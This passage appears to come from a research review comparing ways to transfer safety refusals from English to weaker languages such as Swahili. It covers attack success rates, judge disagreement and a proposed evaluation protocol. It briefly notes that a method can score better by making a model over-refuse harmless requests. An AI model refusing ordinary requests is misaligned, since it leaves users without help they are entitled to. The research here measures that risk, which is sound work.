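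The results depend heavily on which model wrote the training answers. When Qin and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on answers from Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-4o, ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 9.1% to 13.0% for MPO, from 19.0% to 21.5% for fine-tuning, and from 18.9% to 21.3% for DPO. MPO's increase of 3.9 percentage points was larger than the original gap between MPO and self-distillation, which doesn't use written answers.

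MPO's original recipe also differs from the version in this comparison, which translates each English pair. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new pair in each language. The English margin may be a poor target for a different pair, but the harm could be small, because a constant target worked about as well as individual margins.

Teams also know their own method best. Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings specific to each preference method they ran, and found that a batch size of 8 always worked best. Qin and colleagues gave all the methods the same choice of learning rates, but tried only batch sizes of 16 and 32. Bu and colleagues tested several values for the weight, temperature and layer of their own loss, but describe no such search for MPO or SDRRL.

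The choice of judge changes the gaps between methods and sometimes their order. Qin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 grade the same PKU-SafeRLHF answers that GPT-4o had graded. One of the two versions of self-distillation ranked first under every judge. But on Qwen3-8B, the better version's lead over SDRRL shrank from 2.6 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with GPT-5.5 and 0.7 with GLM-5.2. On Llama-3-8B, rDPO's ASR fell from 6.4% with GPT-4o to 1.4% with GPT-5.5, slightly lower than on-policy self-distillation's 1.7%.

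For about 13% of the 280,000 answers, at least two judges disagreed on whether the answer was a failure. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on over 97% of a sample, but they read English translations, and the sample came only from the self-distilled models.

### Missing comparisons

None of the four teams trained a model on each of the four targets. Qin and colleagues left out representations, and the other three teams left out token distributions.

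The rankings also use only harmful prompts, so a method can rank higher by making a model refuse too much. The appendix by Qin and colleagues mentions tests on harmless questions but gives no results. General knowledge tests are a weak substitute, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

There is little evidence on larger models. Yang and colleagues ran LASA on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the ASR stayed at about 4%, but they compared it with other methods only on smaller models. Zhao and colleagues tried MPO on Aya-101, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, and the Arabic ASR on another set of harmful prompts fell from 20.3% to 9.8%. They didn't compare MPO with other methods in that test either. It is unknown whether the ranking at 8 billion parameters holds at 30 billion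 or more.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Choose at least two models, one that writes the weak language well and one that doesn't, and include one with more than 10 billion parameters. Test all of them before training.
2. Build one set of material for every target. Each harmful prompt needs an English and a Swahili version, with the model's own English refusal and a harmful answer, both translated and checked. Harmless prompts with similar wording need a helpful answer as the preferred one and a refusal as the dispreferred one.
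3. Take all four signals from that set. The output run trains on the preferred Swahili answers. The distribution run matches the probabilities that a frozen copy with English context gives along the same answers. The margin run uses both answers, and the representation run matches each Swahili prompt's hidden state to the frozen English one. On-policy training should be a separate run, so that its effect isn't mistaken for that of the target.
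4. Give every run the same limit on GPU time and the same number of tuning attempts, including attempts at settings that only one method has. Select the final version on prompts that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Report the cost of data separately, since Qin and colleagues estimate $1,200 for preference pairs and nothing for self-distillation's answers.
5. Treat protection of the strong domain as a separate factor. Run each target once without any protection and once with the same penalty or the same replayed English data.
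6. Repeat the experiment with Swahili left out of the training languages. A method that needs Swahili examples may still be the best choice for Swahili, but not for a language without data.
7. Label every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid, and record its language separately. Use judges from at least two developers, and have native speakers read original answers from every method, not just the favourite.
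8. Report refusals of harmless prompts, knowledge and written reasoning alongside the unsafe rate, for each language and not only on average.
9. Train each version at least three times. With 315 prompts and a true rate of 10%, chance alone gives a standard error of 1.7 points in a single language. Repeat runs in the o1-mini experiment differed by up to three points, so a lead of one or two points from a single run is not enough to choose a target.
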